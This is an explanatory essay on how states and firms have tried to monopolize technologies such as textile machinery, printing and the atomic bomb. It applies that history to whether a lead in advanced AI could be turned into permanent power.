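# Monopolizing advanced technology to keep challengers from competing

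## What technology denial is and how technologies escape it

Technology denial is deliberate action by a ruler, state, bloc of states or company to keep others from acquiring or building a technology it holds. Venice forbade its glassmakers to emigrate, and Britain for decades barred the export of textile machinery. The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret, and since 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The target is always a challenger, meaning any foreign or domestic actor that could use the technology to contest the holder's power.

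The three older monopolies all broke down, and officials who run such policies today expect theirs to do the same. According to the think tank CNAS (2020), American export regulators assume that rivals will eventually obtain a technology, match it or overtake it with something newer. They try to keep military adversaries several years behind. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) lists aims ranging from outright long-term denial to a short delay meant to get a country to negotiate. Some make a more ambitious claim about advanced AI, that whoever develops it first could shut everyone else out permanently.

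The claim about AI concerns hoarding, a form of denial that reserves a technology for the ruler. Hoarding is easy to confuse with suppression, another form of denial, which keeps everyone, including the ruler, from using the technology.

### What counts as denial

The holder of a technology can be ahead without denying it to others. A lead is the time by which the holder is ahead, and a lag is the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* recounts, for example, that physicists at Berkeley had a clear lead in building cyclotrons, the early atom-smashing machines, but published many papers on them, and their students built more elsewhere.

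Secrecy is a tool of denial, but a firm may also keep a recipe secret without trying to stop competitors from developing their own. Denial can be entirely public. The Biden administration openly described its chip restrictions as a "high fence around a small yard", which Mastanduno (2025) explains as cutting off advanced technology with military relevance while broader trade with China continues.

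A seller with ordinary market power still wants to sell, only at a better price, whereas technology denial aims to keep the technology from challengers. One company makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives that market the highest possible score on a standard index of concentration. The company's dominance became denial when governments forbade some of its sales. Refusing a sale costs money, and CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* lists lost revenue and reduced competitiveness among the possible harms to a country's own manufacturers. Market power and denial overlap in what economists call foreclosure, where a firm uses its control of a bottleneck to keep an input from its rivals.

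Mutual arms control binds the parties that agree to it. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the same class of weapon and admitted each other's inspectors. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) classes such arrangements as "cooperative management", which rests on rules that all the parties accept. It distinguishes them from three approaches that withhold technology from parties that have agreed to nothing. It argues that, since the Cold War, withholding technology has slowed determined states but rarely stopped them.

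### Foreign rivals and domestic challengers

A foreign rival is outside the reach of the holder's laws, but goods and people must cross a border to reach it. Export controls work at that border by requiring a licence before a good, design or service may pass to foreigners. They do not stop a domestic company, a general or an opposition movement from buying the same equipment at home. The holder can use police, courts and permits against these domestic rivals, for example to ban their research or seize their computers.

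A permanent monopoly would have to hold against both foreign rivals and domestic challengers, and these aims can conflict. To stay ahead of a foreign rival, a holder must give many engineers, suppliers and officers access to the technology, and a domestic challenge may come from these people. A ruler who denied chips to domestic industry would be safer from that industry but would probably lose ground abroad. Tight security against spies, by contrast, reduces the number of insiders, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to advanced AI on security grounds.

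### What a holder can control, and the ways past it

A leak channel is a route by which a controlled technology reaches others. Each thing a holder can control has its own.

| What the holder controls | Usual means | Leak channels |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Ownership of mines and refineries, export licences | Other deposits, new refineries, substitutes, diversion from civilian use |
| Tools | Export licences, pressure on allied suppliers | Purchase through third countries or shell companies, home-built copies |
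| Designs | Classification, trade secrecy, computer security | Espionage, publication, patent documents, independent invention |
| People | Emigration bans, security clearances, employment contracts | Emigration, hiring, loose talk, training of foreign students |
| Finished products | Refusal to sell, or sale of access only | Resale, theft, taking the product apart to learn how it works |
| The right to do research | Patents, licences, outright bans | Work abroad or in secret, inventing around a patent |

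Technology is easiest to control at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls every later step. But even a small breach there can be expensive. During the Cold War the Soviet Union bought nine machines for $17 million, and Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) says they made its submarines twenty times quieter. The range at which American crews could detect the submarines fell from a hundred miles to about five. The US Department of Defense estimated that compensating for this would cost $30 billion.

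The best figures on the relative size of the channels come from commerce. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in 130 lines of business to rate, from one to seven, the ways of learning about a rival's new technology. Independent research came first, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for manufacturing processes. Taking a product apart scored 4.8, but only 4.1 as a way to learn the process behind it. Licensing scored about 4.6, hiring the rival's researchers about 4.0, and conversations 3.6, the lowest score. Patents did not fully protect a technology either, since 60 per cent of the industries rated "inventing around" them as an important limit, above five on the same scale.

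These are opinions about lawful competition, and nobody in the survey faced an embargo on materials or machines. Still, the top rating went to independent research, which a holder cannot stop by guarding its own secrets because the research doesn't draw on them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory once tested this by asking three young physicists, chosen because they didn't know the subject, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, which they did. A holder can stop such research only by withholding its inputs or forbidding it.

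### Tacit knowledge

Gaining access to a technology does not guarantee the ability to use it. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to the technology; in adoption, they put it into production; in integration, they rebuild their existing systems around it; and in stabilization, other actors try to contain or reverse the result. Many followers stall at adoption, in large part because they lack tacit knowledge.

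Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents cannot fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Anyone could read Berkeley's cyclotron papers, but according to Dennis, early builders often failed until they brought in a Berkeley student. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) describes a similar problem in Iran, which had the materials and instructions for uranium centrifuges. Many of its machines broke apart because technicians had assembled them without fabric gloves, and traces of sweat from their bare hands were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

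Stolen plans can even slow a program down. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the European consortium Urenco, but he did not have Urenco's reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete the resulting centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler type on their own took two years on average.

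Dennis concludes that, in general, a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but probably does not stop it. Iran solved its problem by trial and error, which Carrigan guesses set it back some weeks. Dennis describes a more serious failure inside the United States, where the new Livermore laboratory had all the documents from the older laboratory at Los Alamos, yet its first two nuclear tests failed. Livermore was also trying novel designs and materials, so inexperience may not fully explain the failures.

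The protection also weakens over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. People can also carry skills from one country to another. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home, and almost never recruited foreign experts for significant work.

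### How an AI model is made, and how it can be copied

An AI model is software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. The numbers that record those strengths, called weights, make up the trained model. Running the model, or inference, means using its weights to answer a question.

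Training and running AI models both require compute, or processing power, which is measured in operations or in chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier models are those among the most capable at a given time. To limit them, a government can set a training threshold, a legal cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model.

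Training an advanced model is expensive, but the result is a file of weights that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Many companies therefore keep the weights and sell only access, letting customers send questions and receive answers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), reuse, modify or adapt. The developer cannot recall those copies. Even when a company sells only access, a customer can copy some of the model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

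Gallagher and colleagues argue that denial may be feasible where a technology depends on hardware from a few sources but will probably fail where the technology is almost entirely software. AI has elements of both, because a model's weights are as easy to copy as any other file but are useless without chips that very few factories can make.

### The argument for a permanent monopoly

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how power won through AI might never be lost. If AI begins to speed up AI research, capability could grow so fast that even a small lead soon becomes decisive. A state that used such a lead to dominate the world would then be free of the outside competition that has forced past regimes to change. Its power would not have to be permanently secure from the start. A government sure of ten years in power could use them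 to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He considers such outcomes reasonably likely this century. MacAskill writes about the persistence of power and values in general, and applying his argument to technology denial requires five premises.

1. An entrenched power has reason to deny the technology to others. The evidence is historical and economic: what rulers did when a new technology threatened them, including the times they welcomed it, and models of when blocking pays.
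2. The capability depends on inputs few enough to control. Here there are measurements. On Akimitsu's index, which runs up to 10,000, the use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and the advanced packaging of chips 8,100. The speed at which embargoed countries found substitutes bears on this premise too.
3. The holder's lead does not shrink faster than it can be renewed. This calls for measured lags, past and present, such as the few months that *Beyond the Binary* gives open-weight models to catch up with closed ones, and for estimates of how far AI accelerates its own development.
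4. The knowledge does not escape. Histories of espionage, emigration and reinvention count here, as do the security of AI companies and the results of distillation. There is also a question without much precedent, which is what happens to leaks when machines do most of the research.
5. The controls outlast the people and conditions that created them. The lifespans of past embargoes, treaties and regimes are some guide. Beyond that the evidence is mostly theoretical, because nobody has yet watched an institution run by AI grow old.

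The second and fourth premises can partly substitute for each other, because leaked knowledge is of little use to a challenger without chips, and a challenger with plenty of chips may still not know how to use them. Nothing can substitute for the fifth. A monopoly with a steady 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. A permanent monopoly therefore requires the yearly risk to keep falling towards zero, which MacAskill's doubling terms of office are supposed to achieve.

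## Why rulers block or hoard technologies that could unseat them

The argument for a permanent monopoly starts from the premise that an entrenched power has reason to deny technology to others. This is not obvious, because a useful technology makes a country richer and lets its ruler collect more tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains such behaviour as self-preservation. Rulers who would gladly tax the proceeds of a new technology may still block it if they expect to lose their position because of it. The paper calls this the political replacement effect.

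### The political replacement effect

Their model has an incumbent ruler, citizens who produce everything, and an endless supply of would-be rulers. In each period the ruler first decides whether to allow a new technology, which costs nothing and raises everyone's output. Chance then sets the cost of removing the ruler, and the citizens decide whether to do so. Whoever then holds power collects the taxes, and a deposed ruler gets nothing from then on. A successor always adopts the technology, because the citizens have already made their choice for that period.

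An established ruler is usually hard to remove, and adopting a new technology erodes this incumbency advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several ways this could happen. The technology may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may shift unrest to new places, so that a ruler who had learnt where to station troops must spread them thinly. Rulers also tend to be good at governing the kind of society in which they rose to power, and they lose that advantage when the society changes.

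In principle, the citizens could pay the ruler to accept the risk. But nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they have lost the power to enforce the promise, so the ruler may block a technology that would benefit the country as a whole.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the ruler's security. Suppose ruling is worth 100, the technology adds 20, and losing power is worth nothing. The value of each choice is the chance of staying in power multiplied by what ruling is worth under that choice.

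| Ruler's position | Risk of losing power if the ruler blocks | Risk if the ruler adopts | Value of blocking | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately secure | 5% | 25% | **95** | 90 |
| Fully entrenched | 1% | 3% | 99 | **116.4** |
| Strongly contested | 50% | 55% | 50 | **54** |

With these numbers, a ruler blocks a technology whenever adopting it would cut the chance of survival by more than a sixth. Moderately secure rulers block because they have a lot of security and would lose a good part of it. Entrenched rulers adopt because they would stay almost as safe as before, and contested rulers adopt because they have so little security that it makes sense to trade some of it for a larger prize.

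The paper's equations produce the same pattern. A ruler who adopts the technology has an incumbency advantage of μ, and a ruler who refuses it has an advantage of γμ, where γ is greater than 1. If the technology multiplies output by α, the ruler survives with probability 1/2 + μ after adopting and 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, both limited to between 0 and 1. The term α − 1 lowers the chance of survival after a refusal because citizens know that a successor would adopt the technology.

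With α = 1.2 and γ = 3, again chosen for illustration, the ruler's decision depends on the incumbency advantage, μ. When μ = 0, refusing the technology lowers the ruler's chance of survival from 50 to 30 per cent, so the ruler adopts it. When μ = 0.2, refusing raises the chance of survival from 70 to 90 per cent, which is worth more to the ruler than a 20 per cent gain in output, so the ruler blocks it. When μ = 0.5, the ruler is certain to survive either way and adopts it.

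Rulers are more likely to block a technology when they have more to lose. Some of the income from power, such as feudal dues from land, does not grow with new technology, and a ruler with a lot of it risks more by adopting. If the ruler in the table's last row also had 100 of this income, blocking would be the better choice, by 100 to 99. An educated workforce makes adoption more attractive because it gets more out of the technology.

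Foreign threats also give rulers a reason to adopt a technology. Suppose the moderately secure ruler faced a 10 per cent risk of conquest that adopting the technology would remove. Blocking it would then be worth 85.5, less than the 90 from adopting it.

### Railways and factories

Habsburg and Russian officials plainly stated the fear that the model describes. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the empire got its first line only after he died in 1835. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) quotes Friedrich von Gentz, a senior Habsburg official, who did not want the masses to become well off and independent because the government could not then rule them. In Russia, Tsar Nicholas I's finance minister objected that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel" and a restless spirit.

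Russia and Austria both changed course after a shock. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and Alexander II then freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. Austria turned to promoting industry after the revolution of 1848. The rulers' earlier fear that industry would threaten their power proved reasonable, at least in Russia, where the new industrial workforce helped bring about the revolution of 1905.

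Elsewhere, elites allowed industrialization. The House of Lords protected British landowners, who gave up power only gradually. Prussian landowners opposed factories in their region until the 1850s, when they began to ally with industrialists. Acemoglu and Robinson classify both groups as entrenched, while they say American politicians, who had a wide electorate and limited powers, faced strong political competition.

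The officials' statements are good evidence of motive but much weaker evidence that blocking peaks at intermediate security, because Acemoglu and Robinson have no independent measure of how secure each elite was. They judge security from histories whose outcome they already know, and they acknowledge that quantitative measures still need to be developed. For example, they treat Russia's defeat both as a foreign threat and as a blow to the tsar's security at home, and either could explain the reforms. They also overstate how much Russia blocked. They write that it built only one railway line under Nicholas I, but at least two opened during his reign, from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and to Moscow in 1851.

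### Ottoman printing

Writers often cite Ottoman printing as another case of a ruler blocking a technology. Ottoman Muslims had no official printing press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the Ottoman delay in adopting mass printing to the sultans' need for legitimacy. Religious scholars taught students face to face, and their support helped persuade subjects to pay taxes. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars' control over knowledge and, with it, the sultan's revenue. Firearms strengthened the troops who enforced the sultan's rule, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. This contrast counts against the older view that Ottoman culture was hostile to new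 technology in general.

Historians have since cast doubt on the ban itself. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to its European origins. According to the historian Blair (2023), Schwartz could document only two decrees, neither of them a ban, though some sources mention four bans. The first decree, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold printed books in Arabic, and the second, from 1727, authorised İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul. The death penalty story comes from a 1584 French book by André Thevet, who offered no evidence for it.

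The supposed dates of the ban are also hard to reconcile with other events. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, notes that Bayezid accepted a printed Italian geography as a gift in 1483, the year in which Thevet placed the ban. Ten years later, Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul without needing special permission. Leber suspects that Muslim demand for printed books was low enough for imports to meet it. This explanation fits what happened after 1727. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, finds that printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking lands began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

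Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has found the edict, but they still think a severe restriction existed, partly because the 1727 decree refers to unveiling printing "like a bride". The decree did exclude religious books, which Leber thinks were what most readers wanted. This exclusion fits a partial restriction that protected the scholars, but it is poor evidence of a ban lasting more than two centuries. The state may even have used printing before it licensed a press. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, although forgers may have made them.

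### Whether economic losers block technology instead

Paul Rycaut, a seventeenth-century English diplomat whom Leber quotes, attributed the supposed Ottoman ban on printing to the sultans' fear that learning would endanger their government and to the threat printing posed to scribes' livelihoods. His point about the scribes is an early form of the main alternative explanation to the political replacement effect. In that alternative, the people who block a technology are those whose income it would destroy, whether or not they rule.

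There are clear cases of groups resisting new technology. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Acemoglu cites, interprets the Luddites as well-organised English handloom weavers who fought the new textile machines and were crushed by the government. The scribes' guild of Paris did better, but Coşgel and colleagues report that it delayed the printing press by only 20 years.

Acemoglu and Robinson object that economic loss alone is a weak reason for a powerful group to block a technology. If the group expected to stay in power, it could allow the technology and tax the people who gained from it. They cite British landowners, who accepted industry although it lowered the value of their land.

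This objection assumes that the powerful can tax the new income efficiently. Acemoglu gives economic losers more weight in his Nobel lecture. An elite without good ways of taxing others may resist a technology that threatens its businesses but not its power. He attributes nineteenth-century resistance to industrial technology to both kinds of threat.

The two are hard to separate in practice because wealth helps people gain and keep power. But the fate of the Luddites and the Paris scribes suggests that threatened trades rarely hold out for long on their own. To keep a technology out for generations, they would probably need the state's help, and its rulers would need their own reason to give it.

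### From suppression to hoarding

In the model, a ruler who blocks a technology also goes without it, so blocking is a form of suppression. That is a poor choice if the technology strengthens whoever owns it, as firearms do. Acemoglu and Robinson exclude such technologies by assuming that γ is never below 1, which means that adoption never adds to the incumbency advantage. If γ could fall below 1, a ruler with any incumbency advantage would become richer and safer by adopting, and would have no reason to block.

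Suppressing a technology is also risky for a ruler with strong foreign rivals. Tokugawa Japan, known for restricting firearms, largely escaped this danger until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Hoarding reduces the risk because the ruler still has the technology.

Acemoglu briefly mentions that instead of blocking a new technology, an elite may try to monopolise the opportunities it creates, accepting a smaller economic gain in return for a lower risk of losing power. The elite may also use surveillance and repression, or take over new economic roles itself, as Egypt's generals did when they became business owners.

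To add hoarding to the earlier illustration, suppose that reserving the technology halves its benefit, from 20 to 10, because fewer people use it, but also lowers the moderately secure ruler's risk of losing power from 5 to 2 per cent. Hoarding is then worth 107.8, compared with 95 for blocking and 90 for open adoption.

A fully entrenched ruler has less need to hoard. Even if hoarding kept the risk of losing power at 1 per cent, it would be worth 108.9, less than the 116.4 from letting everyone use the technology. But if others could use the technology to undermine the ruler's entrenchment, and open access raised the risk above about 9 per cent, this ruler would also do better to hoard. For AI, the first premise therefore depends heavily on how much a challenger could do with the technology.

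Acemoglu shows that elites who care more about the future are more likely to block a technology that could unseat them, because losing power would also deprive them of its benefits in all the later years. A ruler who hoped to govern permanently would be an extreme case, and would have the same reason to prefer hoarding the technology over letting others adopt it freely.

The 2000 model can't be used to judge how well hoarding would work, because it assumes that a technology, once adopted, raises every citizen's output and that the ruler cannot choose who uses it. Blocking doesn't keep the technology from a challenger in the model either, since any successor can introduce it immediately after taking power.

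The ruler in the model also cannot hold back foreign rivals. A country's chance of escaping invasion depends on the ratio of its own technology to the enemy's, but the ruler can only raise the country's own. A real government can also try to hold the enemy back, as Britain did when it industrialised at home while barring the export of textile machinery. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the enemy stays behind, and the model takes the enemy's technology as given.

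## Controlling materials and secrets: the American atomic monopoly

Between 1943 and 1949 the United States tried to hold back a foreign rival, which the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model cannot do. It bought up the raw material for atomic bombs and kept the methods of making them secret, mainly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Few such attempts have started from a better position. The United States had the world's largest economy and allies who ruled most of the known uranium mines, while the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war. The monopoly still lasted only four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

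An atomic bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The practical choices in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium has to be made from uranium in a reactor. Both therefore require uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, treated control of the ore as a way to block rival bomb programs.

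### Buying up the ore

Groves first needed to know where the uranium was. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he launched a secret survey whose staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy what the survey found. The Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

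The richest known uranium deposit was in the Belgian Congo. Paul-Henri Spaak, Belgium's foreign minister, set out the terms of sale in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944). The Trust would receive ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. For ten years after that delivery, the American and British governments would have first refusal on all the colony's uranium and thorium. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but would need both governments' agreement before using any to produce energy.

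The Trust wanted thorium because a reactor can turn it into another fissile form of uranium. By December 1945 it controlled exports of thorium-bearing sands from Travancore, a princely state in India, and was trying to gain control of all the uranium in Portugal. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that Groves wanted to extract high-grade ore as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The committee, which supervised the Trust, reaffirmed his aim of exclusive control over all deposits worldwide, at least until a wider international arrangement could replace it.

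Groves summed up the Trust's position on 3 December 1945 in a memorandum, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust* (1945).

| Resource | Share held by the Trust's group of countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits, ready for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, ten or more years ahead and at any cost | 35% (United States, India) | Russia, Argentina |
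| Thorium | About 65% (India, Brazil) | Not stated |

Groves called the figures rough and wrote that there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium. But he did not expect the gaps to matter soon. He thought Russia's ore was so poor that the country could use it only if it ignored the cost completely.

Percentages of the world's uranium supply were a poor guide to security in any case, because a challenger needs only a certain amount. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium took 150 tons, roughly a ninth of the uranium in the Congo contract alone.

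### Secrecy at home and the break with Britain

Congress made atomic secrecy permanent law with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, the act transferred the atomic program from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the government's wartime monopoly on atomic research and development.

The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Unlike ordinary military secrets, this information was secret without an official classifying it, so the category could include the work of a private scientist who had never seen a government file. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who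 passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act also gave the government ownership of all fissile material and ruled out patents on atomic weapons, which shut out domestic challengers as well as foreign ones.

The rule covered civilian atomic power because producing it uses much of the same knowledge as building a bomb. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the U.S. State Department later published, argued that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from producing bombs.

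The act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had pushed the Americans into starting a full-scale program and had then worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In a September 1944 agreement, Roosevelt had promised Churchill full collaboration after the war until both governments agreed to end it (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). But according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Roosevelt didn't show the agreement to any of his advisers. Congress passed the act largely unaware of his promise.

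Britain still had a claim on the ore. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, the British asked for half of the Trust's supplies for themselves and Canada. In January 1948 they gave up their say in the bomb's use, and their share of Congo ore for two years, in exchange for limited technical information. By then the act had led Britain to decide to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The act also came too late to protect the bomb's design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already passed to Moscow.

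### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials expected the monopoly to end and wanted to bargain with it while it lasted. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Truman in April 1945 that the United States could almost certainly not keep its position indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). In September he urged a direct approach to Moscow and argued that when the Soviet Union got the bomb mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner by then (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*).

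In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), a U.S. State Department committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The committee did not think inspectors could police national programs, because the same mines and reactors could serve peaceful and military purposes. Under its plan, a country would break the rules simply by running such a plant on its own.

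Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Violators would face punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its lead until an adequate system of control was working, and would then stop making bombs and dispose of its stock. In November 1945, Bush and Groves had already assumed in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that their country would go on making bomb material during negotiations. In discussions published by the U.S. State Department, Admiral Turner reminded the American delegation that it had made no definite commitment to destroy existing bombs.

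The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty first to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and controls later. Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to open a closed country to foreign surveyors and give up control of its mines while the Americans still had bombs. If the scheme then collapsed, the United States would still know how to build bombs and the Soviet Union would have lost time. Moscow also expected a Western majority on the new authority and would have had no veto over its decisions. Stalin had also already ordered the development of a Soviet bomb.

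The sequence Gromyko proposed had the same defect in reverse, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

Soviet physicists understood the basic science before the war. Yakov Zel'dovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a nuclear chain reaction in 1939, according to Chernyshev (2025), who works at Russia's oldest nuclear weapons laboratory and writes partly to celebrate its record. In 1940 two physicists in Kharkov proposed a workable scheme for a nuclear explosive, but the Wilson Center reports that the country's leading experts dismissed it. Only about 140 physicists in the main institutes were working on nuclear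 questions at the end of 1945, but by 1950 new university faculties were supplying 1,200 specialists a year.

Spies told these physicists what the Americans were doing. In late 1942 Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, studied more than 200 intelligence reports (Oleynikov, 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). He could not reveal his sources to colleagues, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them do the research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). At least four spies worked at Los Alamos, and historians identified one of them, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only decades later (The Moscow Times, 2019, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*). Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail there but caught none of the spies (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent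 in the British embassy in Washington, also informed Moscow about the Trust's work.

Soviet leaders had good intelligence on the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even on the eve of the first American test. A KGB officer later explained that Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, had distrusted the reports. The bombing of Hiroshima removed the doubt, and two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin's government put Beria in charge of a crash program. By using the bomb, the United States had revealed that one could be built, and secrecy rules could not make that fact secret again.

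Within days of the Nagasaki bombing, the American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bombs. Scientists wanted the public to be informed, and Groves wanted to set limits on what anyone could discuss. The physicist Henry Smyth left out many technical details but explained which methods of producing fissile material had worked, so readers could avoid some dead ends. The Soviet government printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

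Attempts to hide details could give information away. In a later edition of the Smyth Report, American officials removed a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped their reactors. The Russian translation followed the later edition but included the missing sentence, which suggests that somebody had compared the two editions. Groves had worried about a similar problem in 1943, when Soviet buyers ordered a small amount of uranium through the wartime aid program. Oleynikov reports that Groves had the order approved because a refusal would have hinted at the American project.

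The Soviet project's main shortage was uranium. Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The Western allies had tried to keep German stocks out of Soviet hands. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, written for the CIA, they bombed the factory near Berlin that made Germany's uranium metal because it lay in the future Soviet zone. Soviet search teams still found nearly 100 tons of oxide there. Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin then learned that more was in a town called Neustadt. They found over 100 tons in barrels at a leather tannery in the last of the ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone.

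Altogether the teams sent home about 300 tons of uranium compounds, which Oleynikov concludes was enough to start both the first Soviet research reactor, in December 1946, and the plutonium reactor, in June 1948. Some of the German uranium had come from the Belgian Congo before the Trust existed. Mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany added more, and the New York Review of Books describes the use of prison labour to mine new deposits in Central Asia. By 1949, according to Chernyshev, about 73 per cent of the Soviet Union's natural uranium had come from Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Trust could buy ore from friendly governments, but it had no access to territory the Red Army occupied. Groves had also treated cost as a barrier, but Stalin was willing to disregard it.

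German specialists helped turn the ore into usable metal. American and British forces interned ten leading German scientists near London, but others went to the Soviet Union, some willingly and some under duress. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production in Germany, did the same work near Moscow and won a Stalin Prize. Soviet officials called the Germans' contribution insignificant. The CIA concluded that they had "greatly accelerated" Soviet nuclear research, but Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, points out that the CIA's reports relied on interviews with the returning Germans. Soviet agents also bought goods in the United States, and Lowenhaupt identifies about $3 million worth that were apparently for the atomic program.

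Even detailed plans did not replace tacit knowledge. Soviet agents had obtained blueprints of the American plant at Oak Ridge that separated uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The Soviet plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines and at first produced nothing. Leaks and corrosion forced its operators to replace nearly 5,000 compressors, and even then the uranium reached only 75 per cent purity, short of the 90 per cent they needed. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so this failure didn't delay it.

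### How much time espionage saved

The Federation of American Scientists cites some estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union about two years. Wellerstein thinks any figure is hard to establish. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing fissile material.

The timetable supports his caution. Workers finished the plutonium parts for the first bomb in August 1949, the month of the test, so having a stolen design ready earlier would have saved no time. Information that sped up plutonium production could have saved time. In 1943, for instance, Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium after learning that the Americans had a working reactor. But Chernyshev argues that even an earlier decision to speed up the program would have made little difference, because the Soviet Union had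 so little uranium.

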